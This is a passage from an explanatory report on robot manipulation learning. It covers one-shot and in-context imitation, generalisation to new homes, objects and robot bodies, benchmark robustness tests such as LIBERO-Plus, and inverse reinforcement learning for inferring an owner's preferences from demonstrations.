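For the large test, Dreczkowski and colleagues demonstrated 1,000 tasks once each, using 402 objects. This took 17 hours, or about a minute per task. The robot then attempted each task twice, among 5 to 20 distracting objects, with the target moved and turned by up to 45 degrees. It succeeded in 78.25% of these 2,000 attempts. On 100 further tasks with objects not used in any demonstration, it succeeded in 68% of 200 attempts. Success rates were above 80% for wiping, stirring, placing and grasping, because these tasks tolerate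 small errors in the gripper's position.

No single cause dominated the failures on the demonstrated tasks. Errors in estimating the object's position or orientation caused 23.9% of them. In one example, the system missed a kettle's small spout and turned the gripper the wrong way round. Choosing an unsuitable demonstration caused 22.3%, and failing to separate the object from its surroundings in the image caused 19.5%. Most of the other failures came from tasks in which the robot was already holding something and held it differently than in the demonstration.

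Replay cannot correct an error once the interaction has begun. If the gripper starts 10 centimetres from the object and the estimated angle is 5 degrees off, the gripper will end up almost 9 millimetres to one side. This hardly matters for wiping, but a plug will miss its socket. But failures are easier to anticipate than with a neural policy, because a person can check the estimated position before the arm moves and stop it if the estimate is wrong. Adding a task only requires storing another recording, which leaves the existing skills untouched.

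### Using a demonstration as input

In-context learning leaves the network's weights unchanged as well, but the network interprets the demonstration itself. The policy receives the recording $d$ along with the current observation and the instruction:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell, d)$$

Fine-tuning would instead use $d$ to change $\theta$. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning for Robots* that where a system stores the information determines how long it lasts. A fine-tuned skill remains in the weights. A robot that learned in context needs the recording each time it performs the task, although software can store it so that the user doesn't have to repeat the demonstration.

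Behavior Prompting Policy, a research system from *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026), is a fairly simple example. A person demonstrates the task with a hand-held gripper that carries an iPhone. The software cuts the recording into chunks, typically one per second. Each chunk contains one set of images, the gripper's position when they were taken, and all the actions until the next chunk. The network turns each chunk into a list of numbers.

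While the robot works, the network compares its current observation with every chunk through a calculation called attention. In its basic form,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The vector $q$ represents the current observation, while $k_i$ and $v_i$ represent chunk $i$. The more closely $q$ matches $k_i$, the larger the chunk's weight $\alpha_i$ in the summary $c$. If the match scores $q \cdot k_i$ for three chunks are 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the weight. The rest of the network uses $c$ and the current observation to choose the next actions. Patel and colleagues found that the policy's attention moved through the demonstration as the robot worked, so the recording served as a series of intermediate goals.

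A network with attention learns to follow a demonstration only if its training requires it to. The usual method takes two recordings of the same task with the objects arranged differently, supplies one as $d$, and trains the network to predict the actions in the other. The network can't succeed by copying the actions in $d$, because the objects are in different places, or by ignoring $d$, provided that the scene and the instruction leave several tasks possible. If each training scene allows only one task, however, the network can infer the task from the scene and never learn to use the demonstration.

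Teaching a robot a task from a single demonstration was hard for a long time. *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning* (Mandi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested earlier methods that had worked well when training and testing involved variations of a single task. When one of the better methods was trained on seven simulated tasks together, its success rate at picking up and placing objects fell from 74.4% to 19.5%. The paper's own method also fell, from 88.5% to 42.1%.

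Patel and colleagues found that a larger variety of training tasks helped in-context learning more than additional demonstrations of each task. They trained their policy on 2,000 simulated drawings, with five demonstrations of each, and had it copy new drawings by a person onto a board at a different angle. Its error was 80.7% lower than that of a similar policy given only a picture of the finished drawing, and 47.9% lower on a real arm. Leaving the actions out of the demonstration, or keeping less than one chunk per second, made the copies worse.

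They also trained a laundry-folding policy on only three tasks. A policy that received written instructions chose and completed the right fold in 74 of 75 attempts, while one that received demonstrations did so in 59. When the task was to fold a shirt from the bottom up, the policy that received demonstrations succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts and folded the right sleeve instead in six. With three possible folds, a few words specify the task exactly, and three tasks were probably too few for the network to learn to interpret a demonstration.

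General language models do not automatically benefit from a demonstration when they control robots. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which a language model chose the robot's actions directly and a single demonstration did not improve performance overall.

### Does the robot follow the demonstration?

A robot may achieve a high success rate after one demonstration without using the demonstration, if its network recognizes the task from the scene or the instruction. Ren and colleagues tested for this by removing the demonstration and by replacing it with a wrong one.

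Their system first converts each demonstration into what the robot would have recorded itself, with the same camera positions and types of movement. For a video of human hands, software rebuilds the scene in a simulator, where a simulated copy of the robot repeats what the person did to the objects. This lets people demonstrate with their bare hands, although a reviewer spends an average of three and a half minutes checking each video. While the robot works, a tracker compares its camera images with the demonstration to find the matching moment. The network then receives the part of the demonstration from one second before that moment to three seconds after it, and predicts the next two seconds of action and an image of how the scene should look at the end of them. If the robot fails to grasp an object, the scene may again resemble an earlier part of the demonstration, and the tracker can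 return to that part so the robot can try again.

On six new tasks that drew mostly on familiar skills, the system succeeded 57.5% of the time, compared with 43.0% for π0.5 and 47.5% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, although both of those models were fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task. When Ren and colleagues retrained HOST on their own robot data, it succeeded only 15.7% of the time on the same six tasks, compared with the 62% that Chen and colleagues measured in their own lab. This gap suggests that a one-demonstration success rate is a poor guide to results on another robot, although the tasks also differed and a team may tune its own method better than a rival's.

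More pretraining improved the robot's general skill and greatly increased how much it gained from a single recorded demonstration. After 400 hours of pretraining, success on the six tasks was 13.3% with a demonstration and 8.5% for a model that had only written instructions. After 10,000 hours, success rose to 57.5% with a demonstration and 13.7% with only written instructions.

Ren and colleagues then gave the robot demonstrations that contradicted its instructions, for example showing a different object or a different order of steps. They used six tasks, with 50 attempts per task in each condition. Success at the instructed task fell from 67.3% with a correct demonstration to 23.7% with a wrong one. In one task, the robot had to put an apple, a pumpkin and a gourd into a pot in a given order. It followed that order in 96% of attempts with the correct demonstration and in 14% with the wrong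 one.

This is strong evidence that the robot used the demonstration, especially its choice of object and order of steps. It also means the written instruction was a weak safeguard. If the owner accidentally supplies yesterday's recording, or changes her mind about the order and says so only in words, the robot will probably do what the recording shows.

### What large-scale pretraining adds

Skild AI measured the effect of prior data over a wider range. It trained pairs of models on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of the same data. One model in each pair took written instructions, and the other took a video demonstration. On tasks from the training data, the model with written instructions led by 53% to 43% at 1,000 hours but fell behind as the data grew. On new tasks at 100,000 hours, the model with a demonstration reached 66% and the one with written instructions reached 9%.

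These figures are average success rates for individual steps. People intervened after failures to let the robot attempt the remaining steps, so the figures don't measure how often it completes a whole task unaided. If a task had ten steps, each with an independent 66% chance of success, the robot would complete all ten without help about 1.6% of the time. S1 sometimes retries a failed step, which would raise its chances.

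Skild AI also fine-tuned its language model on increasing numbers of demonstrations of new tasks. It estimates that this model would need about 380 demonstrations to match the 66% that S1 reached in context with one ($n^*(66\%)$ is about 380 for the fine-tuned model and 1 for S1). With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model reached 86%. Learning from one demonstration is clearly better for someone who needs a robot to do a new task tonight, but fine-tuning may be worth the effort for a job the robot will do every day.

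A few minutes of teaching can also make a robot succeed much more often. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, also from August 2026, reports results on ten short tasks such as opening jars and unzipping a pouch. With one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as input, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. After ten small weight updates on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. The updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model mostly adjusted skills it already had. Recording the extra demonstrations takes the user about five minutes, plus the time to reset the objects, so limiting her to one would save very little time here and lower the success rate by 24 percentage points.

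GEN-1.5 can learn in context, although Generalist AI did not train it to. During more than eight months of pretraining, the model learned from continuous stretches of activity in homes, warehouses and factories, and never from a demonstration followed by an unrelated scene. The company is unsure why the ability appeared. One possibility it suggests is that physical work is repetitive, so a model that predicts what comes next may learn to detect a pattern and continue it. In-context learning therefore does not always require training on matched pairs, although that is the usual method.

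### Built-in structure or large-scale pretraining

MT3's 78.25% is higher than the rates for Any2Act, S1 and GEN-1.5, but the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as a new task. Dreczkowski and colleagues call a task "seen" if the robot has one demonstration of it, and "unseen" if it has demonstrations only with other objects. Ren and colleagues and Skild AI call a task "unseen" if it was missing from pretraining, even though the robot still gets a demonstration of it. MT3's figure for seen tasks is therefore the closer match to their figures for unseen ones. MT3 also had to perform only one interaction per attempt.

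Dreczkowski and colleagues suggest that a planner could link several MT3 skills to do longer jobs. If each skill had an independent 78.25% chance of success, a chain of five would succeed 29% of the time without retries. Ren and colleagues tested whole tasks of five and six steps. Without fine-tuning, their robot completed 56% of attempts to put vegetables in a pot and cover it, and 63% of attempts to load a plate with snack canisters and move it. Across all 12 of their tasks, the ability to go back and retry raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. The evidence on long tasks is stronger for large-scale pretraining, at least where prior data for the robot exists.

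Contact-rich tasks are difficult for both approaches. A replayed motion cannot respond when cloth bunches up or a key meets the edge of a lock. Dreczkowski and colleagues describe a robot that often failed to put a book into a backpack because it had to lift the flap with the book, and each backpack's flap behaved differently. A pretrained policy can react to what its cameras see, which can be enough, as GEN-1.5's work on jars and zippers shows. However, Ren and colleagues note that their demonstrations convey how the arms move but not how hard the hands press, and they list inserting, wiping and tightening as tasks that depend on this information. MT3's good results on wiping suggest that rough imitation is enough for some of these tasks, but it probably isn't enough for tightening a lid to the right degree.

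Methods with built-in structure have an advantage on unfamiliar motions. MT3 can replay a movement unlike anything in its memory, as long as it can locate the object, whereas a pretrained policy needs some related skill to draw on. When Ren and colleagues tested tasks that required new skills, such as putting a hair dryer into a cloth bag, they first fine-tuned their system on 20 demonstrations per task. It then reached 72.7%, but with far more than a single demonstration. S1 flipped a pancake without any training on that task. It had been trained on much more data than Any2Act, so what counts as unfamiliar changes as prior data grow.

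For a single short task with a rigid object and little prior data, MT3's approach is hard to beat. A household robot will also have to deal with long tasks, soft materials and interruptions, where the pretrained systems look more promising. Developers could combine the two approaches, for example by using geometry to reach the object and a pretrained policy to handle it.

### Which details matter

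Suppose the owner demonstrates the coffee task once. The arm passes 20 centimetres to the left of the laptop, moves slowly, wobbles near the end and sets the cup down with its handle towards her chair. She cares about the distance from the laptop and the direction of the handle. The slow speed was only a precaution, and the wobble was an accident. The recording contains all four details but doesn't indicate which ones she meant.

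MT3 is designed to record only the interaction, so its recording of this task would begin with the cup already close to its destination. It would discard the curve around the laptop, which belongs to the alignment phase, where a motion planner chooses the path. It would still replay the final wobble. Dreczkowski and colleagues chose this division because the path to an object usually doesn't affect whether the task succeeds, but in this case the owner cares about the path.

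The pairs of recordings used to pretrain a policy influence which details it copies from a demonstration. The network learns to use a detail of one recording if it helps predict the actions in another. Ren and colleagues pair recordings only if the operators grasped and released objects in the same sequence with the same arms, so following that sequence always helps. They do not require operators to keep the same distance from nearby objects. If one operator gave a laptop plenty of room and the next did not, the distance in the first recording would be a poor guide to the distance in the second. A network trained on such pairs would probably copy the order of steps more faithfully than a 20-centimetre detour.

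They also gave the robot five different demonstrations of the same task in turn and compared its predicted arm movements with those in separate recordings. The average error stayed between 0.032 and 0.036 radians per joint, but rose to 0.054 when the demonstration showed a different task. This is reassuring if the differences between demonstrations were accidental, but if one demonstrator had deliberately taken a wider route, the test would not show whether the robot had followed it.

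The success criteria do not settle the question either, because they mostly describe the final state, such as all the rubbish being in the bin. Huang and colleagues note that a robot can put an object in the right place and still violate a requirement to hold it by the handle.

Skild AI presents S1's ability to depart from a demonstration as a strength. In one demonstration, a person dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but S1 performed the same step with a controlled motion. In another, a person watered a plant with a watering can, and S1 used a cup when no can was available. Most owners would welcome both changes. But an unusual detail can also be intentional, such as which way a cup's handle points. If the model corrects that detail as if it were a mistake, it will substitute whatever was common in its training data, which may include little about this owner's habits.

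## Generalising skills to new homes, objects and robots

An arm that carries the cup reliably in the kitchen where its owner taught it may fail in her sister's kitchen, or in her own after she moves the table. Skill generalisation means reaching the same kind of task goal under distribution shift, in situations that differ from those in training. For the coffee task, the shift could take at least six forms:

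- a new position, with the cup at the other end of the same table
- a new object, such as a tall glass in place of the cup
- a new room, with different furniture, lighting and background
- a new instruction, such as "bring my drink over" in place of "move the coffee"
- a new combination of skills, such as taking the cup out of a cupboard and then carrying it, when the arm has practised each part only separately
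- a new robot body, with different joints and a different gripper

A policy's success rate under one of these shifts is a poor guide to its success under the others, because each shift requires a different response. New wallpaper changes the camera image but not the correct action, so the policy can ignore it. If the cup has moved, the correct action changes too, and a policy that ignores the difference will reach for the cup's old position. A new arm needs different joint movements even if nothing in the room has changed.

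As in causal confusion, the wrong cue can fit the demonstrations perfectly. If the cup was in the same spot in every demonstration, "reach for the cup" and "reach for that spot" predict the same actions until someone moves the cup.

### More places or more demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that spreading demonstrations over more places does more to make a skill work widely than recording more of them in the same place. The researchers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 attempts on a real arm. They worked mainly on two tasks. In one, the arm had to pick up a capped bottle, tilt it over a mug as if pouring, and set it down on a coaster. In the other, it had to place a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. Testers gave each step up to three points and divided the total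 by the maximum, so a perfect attempt scored 1.

The researchers then paired each of 32 environments with a different object, trained policies on between one and 32 of these pairs, and tested them in eight new environments with new objects. The results roughly followed a power law:

$$1 - S = \beta X^{-\alpha}$$

$S$ is the average score, $X$ is the number of environment–object pairs in training, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. For the mouse task, $\beta$ was 1.263 and $\alpha$ was 0.683. Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplies the shortfall $1-S$ by $2^{-0.683}$, or about 0.62. For pouring, $\alpha$ was 0.579, so each doubling removes about a third of the shortfall.

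The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from comparing policies trained on the same amount of data. With about 445 demonstrations of the mouse task, the score was 0.39 when they came from four environments and 0.85 when they came from 32. With all 32 environments in the training set, doubling the demonstrations from roughly 1,780 to 3,560 did not raise the score.

The policies handled new objects better than new rooms. After training with eight objects in one room, they scored about 0.8 on both tasks with new objects in that room. After training with one object in eight rooms, they scored 0.69 and 0.60 on the two tasks with the same object in new rooms.

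The researchers recommend about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. Four people collected this much data in one afternoon for two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. The average success rates for the four tasks in the eight new environments ranged from 85% to 92.5%, although pouring succeeded only 40% of the time in one environment.

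Extending the fitted lines much further is risky. The researchers predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environment–object pairs, and the same calculation for pouring gives about 3,200. Each line is fitted to six points, none beyond 32 pairs, and the formula assumes that variety alone can reduce the shortfall to zero. The study also covers only some kinds of generalisation, since each policy performed a single task on a single type of arm. Some of the variety came from outside the demonstrations, because the policies started from a network pretrained on a large collection of images. Without that pretraining, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

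Later work found similar benefits in other settings. Patel and colleagues found that a wider range of training tasks helped in-context learning more than repeated demonstrations did. In the π0.5 experiments, training in more homes improved performance on whole household chores.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink, making a bed and clearing a bedroom floor, in homes that were not in its training data. To supplement their recordings of mobile robots in homes, they used several other kinds of data:

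- recordings of stationary arms in many other homes
- recordings of other types of robot, mostly doing different tasks
- web images with captions, questions and the locations of objects
- robot scenes labelled with a sensible next step, such as "pick up the pillow" for an unmade bed
- sessions in which a person talked a robot through a job

In use, the model first writes the next step in words and then produces one second of movement towards it.

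Black and colleagues measured what each data source contributed by training a version of the model without it. In one test, the robot had to put requested objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer. The full model succeeded with 94% of them. Success fell to 74% without the web data, 49% without the data from other types of robot, and 31% without the data from stationary arms in other homes. In more familiar conditions, removing the web data lowered success only from 83% to 82%. The web data therefore helped mainly with recognising new kinds of object, while the additional robot data also helped in familiar conditions.

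The robot often failed because it chose the wrong object. Without the recordings from other homes, it chose the requested object in only 33% of cases, compared with 94% for the full model. It completed the task in 31% of cases, so it nearly always succeeded once it had chosen correctly. Connecting the words to the scene was a bigger problem than gripping the object.

Performance rose steadily as Black and colleagues added training environments. With about 100, the model performed nearly as well as a comparison model that had also trained in the test homes. This means few of the remaining failures came from a home being unfamiliar, so adding more homes can't help much. The model still made mistakes in its movements and in deciding what to do. The result also depended on the rest of the training data, so a developer who has only recordings from 100 homes should not expect to match it.

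### New combinations and a different robot

π0.5 was an attempt to use familiar skills in new places. With π0.7, Ai and colleagues also tried to get a model to combine skills in new ways and transfer them between robots. Its prompts, which describe how to do a task as well as what to do, help it learn from robots that move differently as well as from clumsy attempts, because a label can indicate which method of control a robot used. During use, a separate network can generate the picture of the scene after the next step, and the policy tries to bring that about.

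Ai and colleagues asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, it completed part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it with one spoken instruction at a time. The team then used several coaching sessions to train the part of the system that writes the next instruction. After this training, which required no new teleoperated demonstrations, the robot could do the task without a coach.

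The robot evidently had most of the physical skills it needed but could not put them in the right order by itself. Ai and colleagues searched the training data for air fryers and found only two episodes of a robot closing one, along with some recordings of a different arm in a public dataset. Those episodes looked quite unlike the new task, which supports the idea that the model combined what it had learned from several sources. However, the training data is so large that a search can easily miss something relevant.

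To test transfer between robots, the team had π0.7 fold shirts with two UR5e industrial arms. They had recorded laundry folding on a small two-armed robot, but the training data included none on the UR5e arms, which are much larger and heavier and have imprecise grippers. The difference in size required a substantially different folding motion. π0.7 succeeded as often as expert human operators who were trying the UR5e arms for the first time. These operators had helped record the original folding data and had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience.

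This result is impressive, but the human operators would probably do better with practice. The UR5e is hard to steer remotely, and the comparison used their first attempts at folding with it. π0.7's training also included some data from the UR5e doing other tasks. The test therefore combined a known task with a known robot for the first time, which is easier than controlling a robot that was absent from training.

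### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

In September 2026, Figure's chief executive announced a much larger test in unfamiliar homes (Adcock, 2026). The company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in a humanoid robot running its new model, Helix 2.5. The robot had to collect toys in a basket, fold towels and make a bed.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes how Figure tested its robot in 30 homes. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the model in every home. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person intervening for safety. The robot had to collect 13 to 15 toys, with at most a minute for each. It had to fold a towel so that the four corners were within an inch of one another, regardless of how the household might prefer it folded. Figure excluded the toys, towels and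 bedding used in the test from the data used to teach the robot the chores.

Figure calls this zero-shot generalisation. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had already learned the three chores from recordings made elsewhere, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* points out.

Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts at chores (56%), according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A model without the same pretraining completed 9%. The pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of videos of people's everyday activities, which participants record with a phone app or wearable cameras. Both models had the same architecture and training on the chores, and the evaluations were blind, so the results are strong evidence that pretraining on human behaviour caused the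 improvement.

However, the comparison model started from random weights, whereas Figure's earlier Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model. The experiment therefore does not show how much better human video is than a vision-language model, the more usual starting point. In the pouring experiments, too, a policy without any visual pretraining failed almost completely.

The scoring rule also makes the gap look larger than scoring each object separately would. Suppose a chore involves 14 toys and the robot has the same independent chance of success with each. A 96% chance per toy gives $0.96^{14}$, or 56%, for the whole chore, and an 84% chance gives 9%. By the same calculation, a robot that succeeds with 94% of objects, as π0.5 did in the drawer test, would finish a 14-object chore 42% of the time. The tests involved different robots and jobs, but 94% per object and 56% per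 chore are much closer levels of performance than they look.

### Using a general model to choose the skills

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a general vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT Astra, directly to a library of ready-made skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid, without using a vision-language-action model. The skills include walking to a location, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer.

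In a new kitchen, the system works in three stages:

1. The robot explores the room. The vision-language model chooses where it should look, and the system saves images, laser scans and the robot's positions.
2. The model uses these records to build a simulated copy of the kitchen, which it can consult about things that are out of view.
3. When a person makes a request, the model chooses a skill and a target, receives a report of what happened, and decides what to do next.

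Huh and colleagues tried this with two requests in a kitchen the robot had not seen. For the first, the robot gathered coffee bags on a kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. In the second, a person said they had forgotten their medicine. The robot used its saved images to work out which drawer the medicine was in, opened the drawer and handed the medicine over. Neither task required demonstrations in that kitchen or further policy training.

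HomeBody gets its plan from a capable general model but can carry it out only with the skills in its library. This is roughly the opposite of π0.7, which could carry out the steps in the air-fryer test but needed help with the plan. HomeBody could probably interpret a vague request for coffee in an unfamiliar room, but it couldn't fold a towel until someone added a folding skill. Developers can replace the vision-language model with a better one without retraining the skills. The evidence so far covers only two jobs in one kitchen, much less than for Helix 2.5. The robot may also be slow, since one clip of it taking an object out of a drawer is sped up by as much as 14 times.

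### High scores from memorised layouts

Results in simulation are less encouraging. Many vision-language-action models succeed at more than 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes such scores largely to rote memorisation. It tests models after changing the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a model makes 200 attempts for each kind of change in each group of ten tasks.

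*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The early model π0 succeeded in 94.2% of attempts on the original tasks, 78.5% with new background textures, 15.8% with a different camera viewpoint and 6.6% with a different starting pose for the arm. OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model, succeeded in 59.7% of attempts when the camera viewpoint changed, but a version without the camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in only 16.8%. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view changes less when someone moves the other camera.

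Further tests by Fei and colleagues support the explanation that the models had memorised layouts. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected several of the models, but moving the target object sharply lowered their success, so they had apparently learned to reach for a location more than for a particular object.

Instructions often had little influence as well. Rewording them reduced performance relatively little, and Fei and colleagues tested whether this was because the models understood language well. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its performance on one group of tasks hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup it had been trained to pick up. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

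More varied training fixed some of these problems. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful simulated attempts in varied scenes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead changes how a model represents its actions. A movement such as "forward and down to the handle" has very different coordinates when the arm starts somewhere else. The method describes each action in a local frame of reference that depends on what the robot observes, so similar movements have similar numbers. The table gives success rates in per cent on the final LIBERO-Plus tasks. Fei and colleagues filtered and rebalanced these tasks after their first tests, so the figures for π0 differ slightly from those above. They measure the effect of varied training against the mixed version of OpenVLA-OFT, which learned all four groups of LIBERO tasks together.

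| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT, mixed version | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training | Local action frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 69.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 66.0 |
| Instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
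| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 |

Varied training nearly solved the problem of camera changes, but the model remained weak when the arm started in a new pose. The local action frame did much better on new starting poses but less well on camera changes. A single average would hide this difference and could easily lead a developer to choose the wrong remedy.

Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 with disturbances at three levels of severity. Success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera shift grew. It also fell from 59.5% to 16.5% as errors in the gripper's reported position increased. When the instruction was paraphrased, success stayed between 61% and 62% at every level. This model does seem to use its instructions, however, because increasingly severe typing errors lowered success from 61% to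 42.5%.

### How both sets of results can hold

π0.5 and Helix 2.5 can work in unfamiliar homes even though related models fail when someone moves a simulated camera. The most important reason is the training data. The standard LIBERO demonstrations show a small number of scenes from a fixed viewpoint, so a model can score well by memorising positions. In recordings from 100 homes, the sink is in a different place each time, and a memorised position would predict the wrong action. Training on varied homes therefore favours policies that find the sink in the image.

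The two kinds of test also change different things. The rooms and towels were new to Helix 2.5 in all 30 homes, but its body and camera placement stayed the same. LIBERO-Plus mostly keeps the rooms and objects similar but moves the camera, sometimes up to twice as far from the scene or as much as 75 degrees around it. A model could fail under such a change and still do well in new homes, as long as its camera stays in the same place on the robot.

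Starting poses are a more practical concern, because a robot in a home rarely begins from the same position. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* varied the gripper's starting height and angle in each demonstration, because policies trained without this variation worked only from certain positions. This variation may partly explain why its policies transferred to new rooms while the LIBERO models struggled to start from a new pose in a familiar one.

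Homes also differ in many ways at once. When Fei and colleagues applied two changes together, success was lower than the separate effects would predict. Helix 2.5's 56% success rate includes such combinations, so it is a better estimate of performance in similar homes than any score from testing one change alone. But it does not show which combinations caused the 183 failures. A robot could succeed in most kitchens and fail nearly every time in one with a dark worktop and a low table.

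The most visible changes to a home may affect the coffee-carrying arm least. If the arm relies on a camera mounted beside the table, knocking that camera a few degrees out of place could do more harm than redecorating the room. The arm's owner could learn more about how well it handles change by moving the cup, starting the arm from another pose and asking for a different cup while the usual one is still in view than by watching it repeat the original task 20 times.

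## Ambiguity: why one demonstration fits many preferences

A robot arm that can find the cup in any kitchen still needs a rule for how far from the laptop to carry it. In a kitchen where its owner has never demonstrated the task, that rule has to come from her earlier demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning uses them to infer a reward function, which requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want.

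### From behaviour to a reward function

A common behavioural model treats people as noisily rational. They usually choose well, and the worse an option is, the less likely they are to take it. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$, then

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')}}$$

To calculate the probability that a person chooses a trajectory, the robot multiplies the trajectory's reward by $\beta$ and takes the exponential. It then divides by the sum of the same quantity over every trajectory the person could have chosen, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. In the first section, the curved path scored 5.5 and the straight path 4. If those were the only options, the person would take the curve 50% of the time with $\beta = 0$, 82% with $\beta = 1$ and 99.8%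 with $\beta = 4$.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to run this model backwards, from paths to weights, when the reward is a weighted sum of features:

1. Add up each feature along every demonstrated path and take the average over the demonstrations.
2. Guess a set of weights and use the formula to calculate how likely each possible path would be.
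3. Calculate the average feature totals that these probabilities predict.
4. If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than predicted, raise its weight. If they contain less, lower it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two sets of averages match.

Many probability distributions over paths match the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no preference that the averages don't require. That choice leads to the exponential formula, which, unlike some other models, gives equally good paths equal probability. If three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that predicts one turn at a time gives 50% to the route with its own first turn and 25% to each of the two that share a turn.

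They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type, speed and sharp turns. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Because the trips had many destinations, the drivers faced many different trade-offs between the same features, whereas a person who carries one cup past one laptop faces only one.

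People can also compare two trajectories without performing either. With only two options, the noisily rational model becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

$P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$, and it depends only on the difference between their rewards.

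### Two paths past a laptop

Suppose that the direct path across the table is 1.0 metre long and passes 10 centimetres from the laptop. The owner leads the arm along a path of 1.4 metres that stays 40 centimetres away. Let the reward be linear in the distance from the laptop and the length of the path, both in metres:

$$r = w_{\text{gap}} \times \text{distance} - w_{\text{len}} \times \text{length}$$

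If she chose the better path, then

$$0.4\,w_{\text{gap}} - 1.4\,w_{\text{len}} > 0.1\,w_{\text{gap}} - 1.0\,w_{\text{len}}$$

which simplifies to $w_{\text{gap}}/w_{\text{len}} > 0.4/0.3 \approx 1.33$. Call this ratio $k$. The demonstration shows only that a metre of distance from the laptop is worth more to her than about 1.33 metres of path.

In a new room, a lamp stands in the way, and gaining the same 30 centimetres of extra distance adds 1.0 metre to the path. The detour is now worthwhile only if $k$ is above $1.0/0.3 \approx 3.33$. Someone with a $k$ of 2 and someone with a $k$ of 5 would both have given the original demonstration, but in the new room the first would want the direct path and the second the detour.

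If she always picks the better path, repeating the demonstration adds no information. If she is noisily rational, how often she chooses each path does add information, but the robot has to know $\beta$ to use it. Suppose $w_{\text{len}} = 1$ and she takes the detour in 73 of 100 attempts. This fits $k = 2$ with $\beta = 5$ and $k = 5$ with $\beta \approx 0.9$ equally well, so the robot can't tell whether she cares moderately about the laptop and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

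The options she turned down can also narrow the range of $k$. Suppose she could have taken a 1.9-metre path that stayed 60 centimetres from the laptop. That would have added 0.5 metres of path to gain 0.2 metres of distance from the laptop, so her choice not to take it shows that $k$ is below 2.5. If the wider path was really available to her, the robot can confidently choose the direct path in the new room.

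Without such evidence, the robot needs a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing methods into three groups. "Best-case" methods use any reward function that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. "Worst-case" methods choose the behaviour that minimises the largest possible loss, and "on-average" methods minimise the expected loss.

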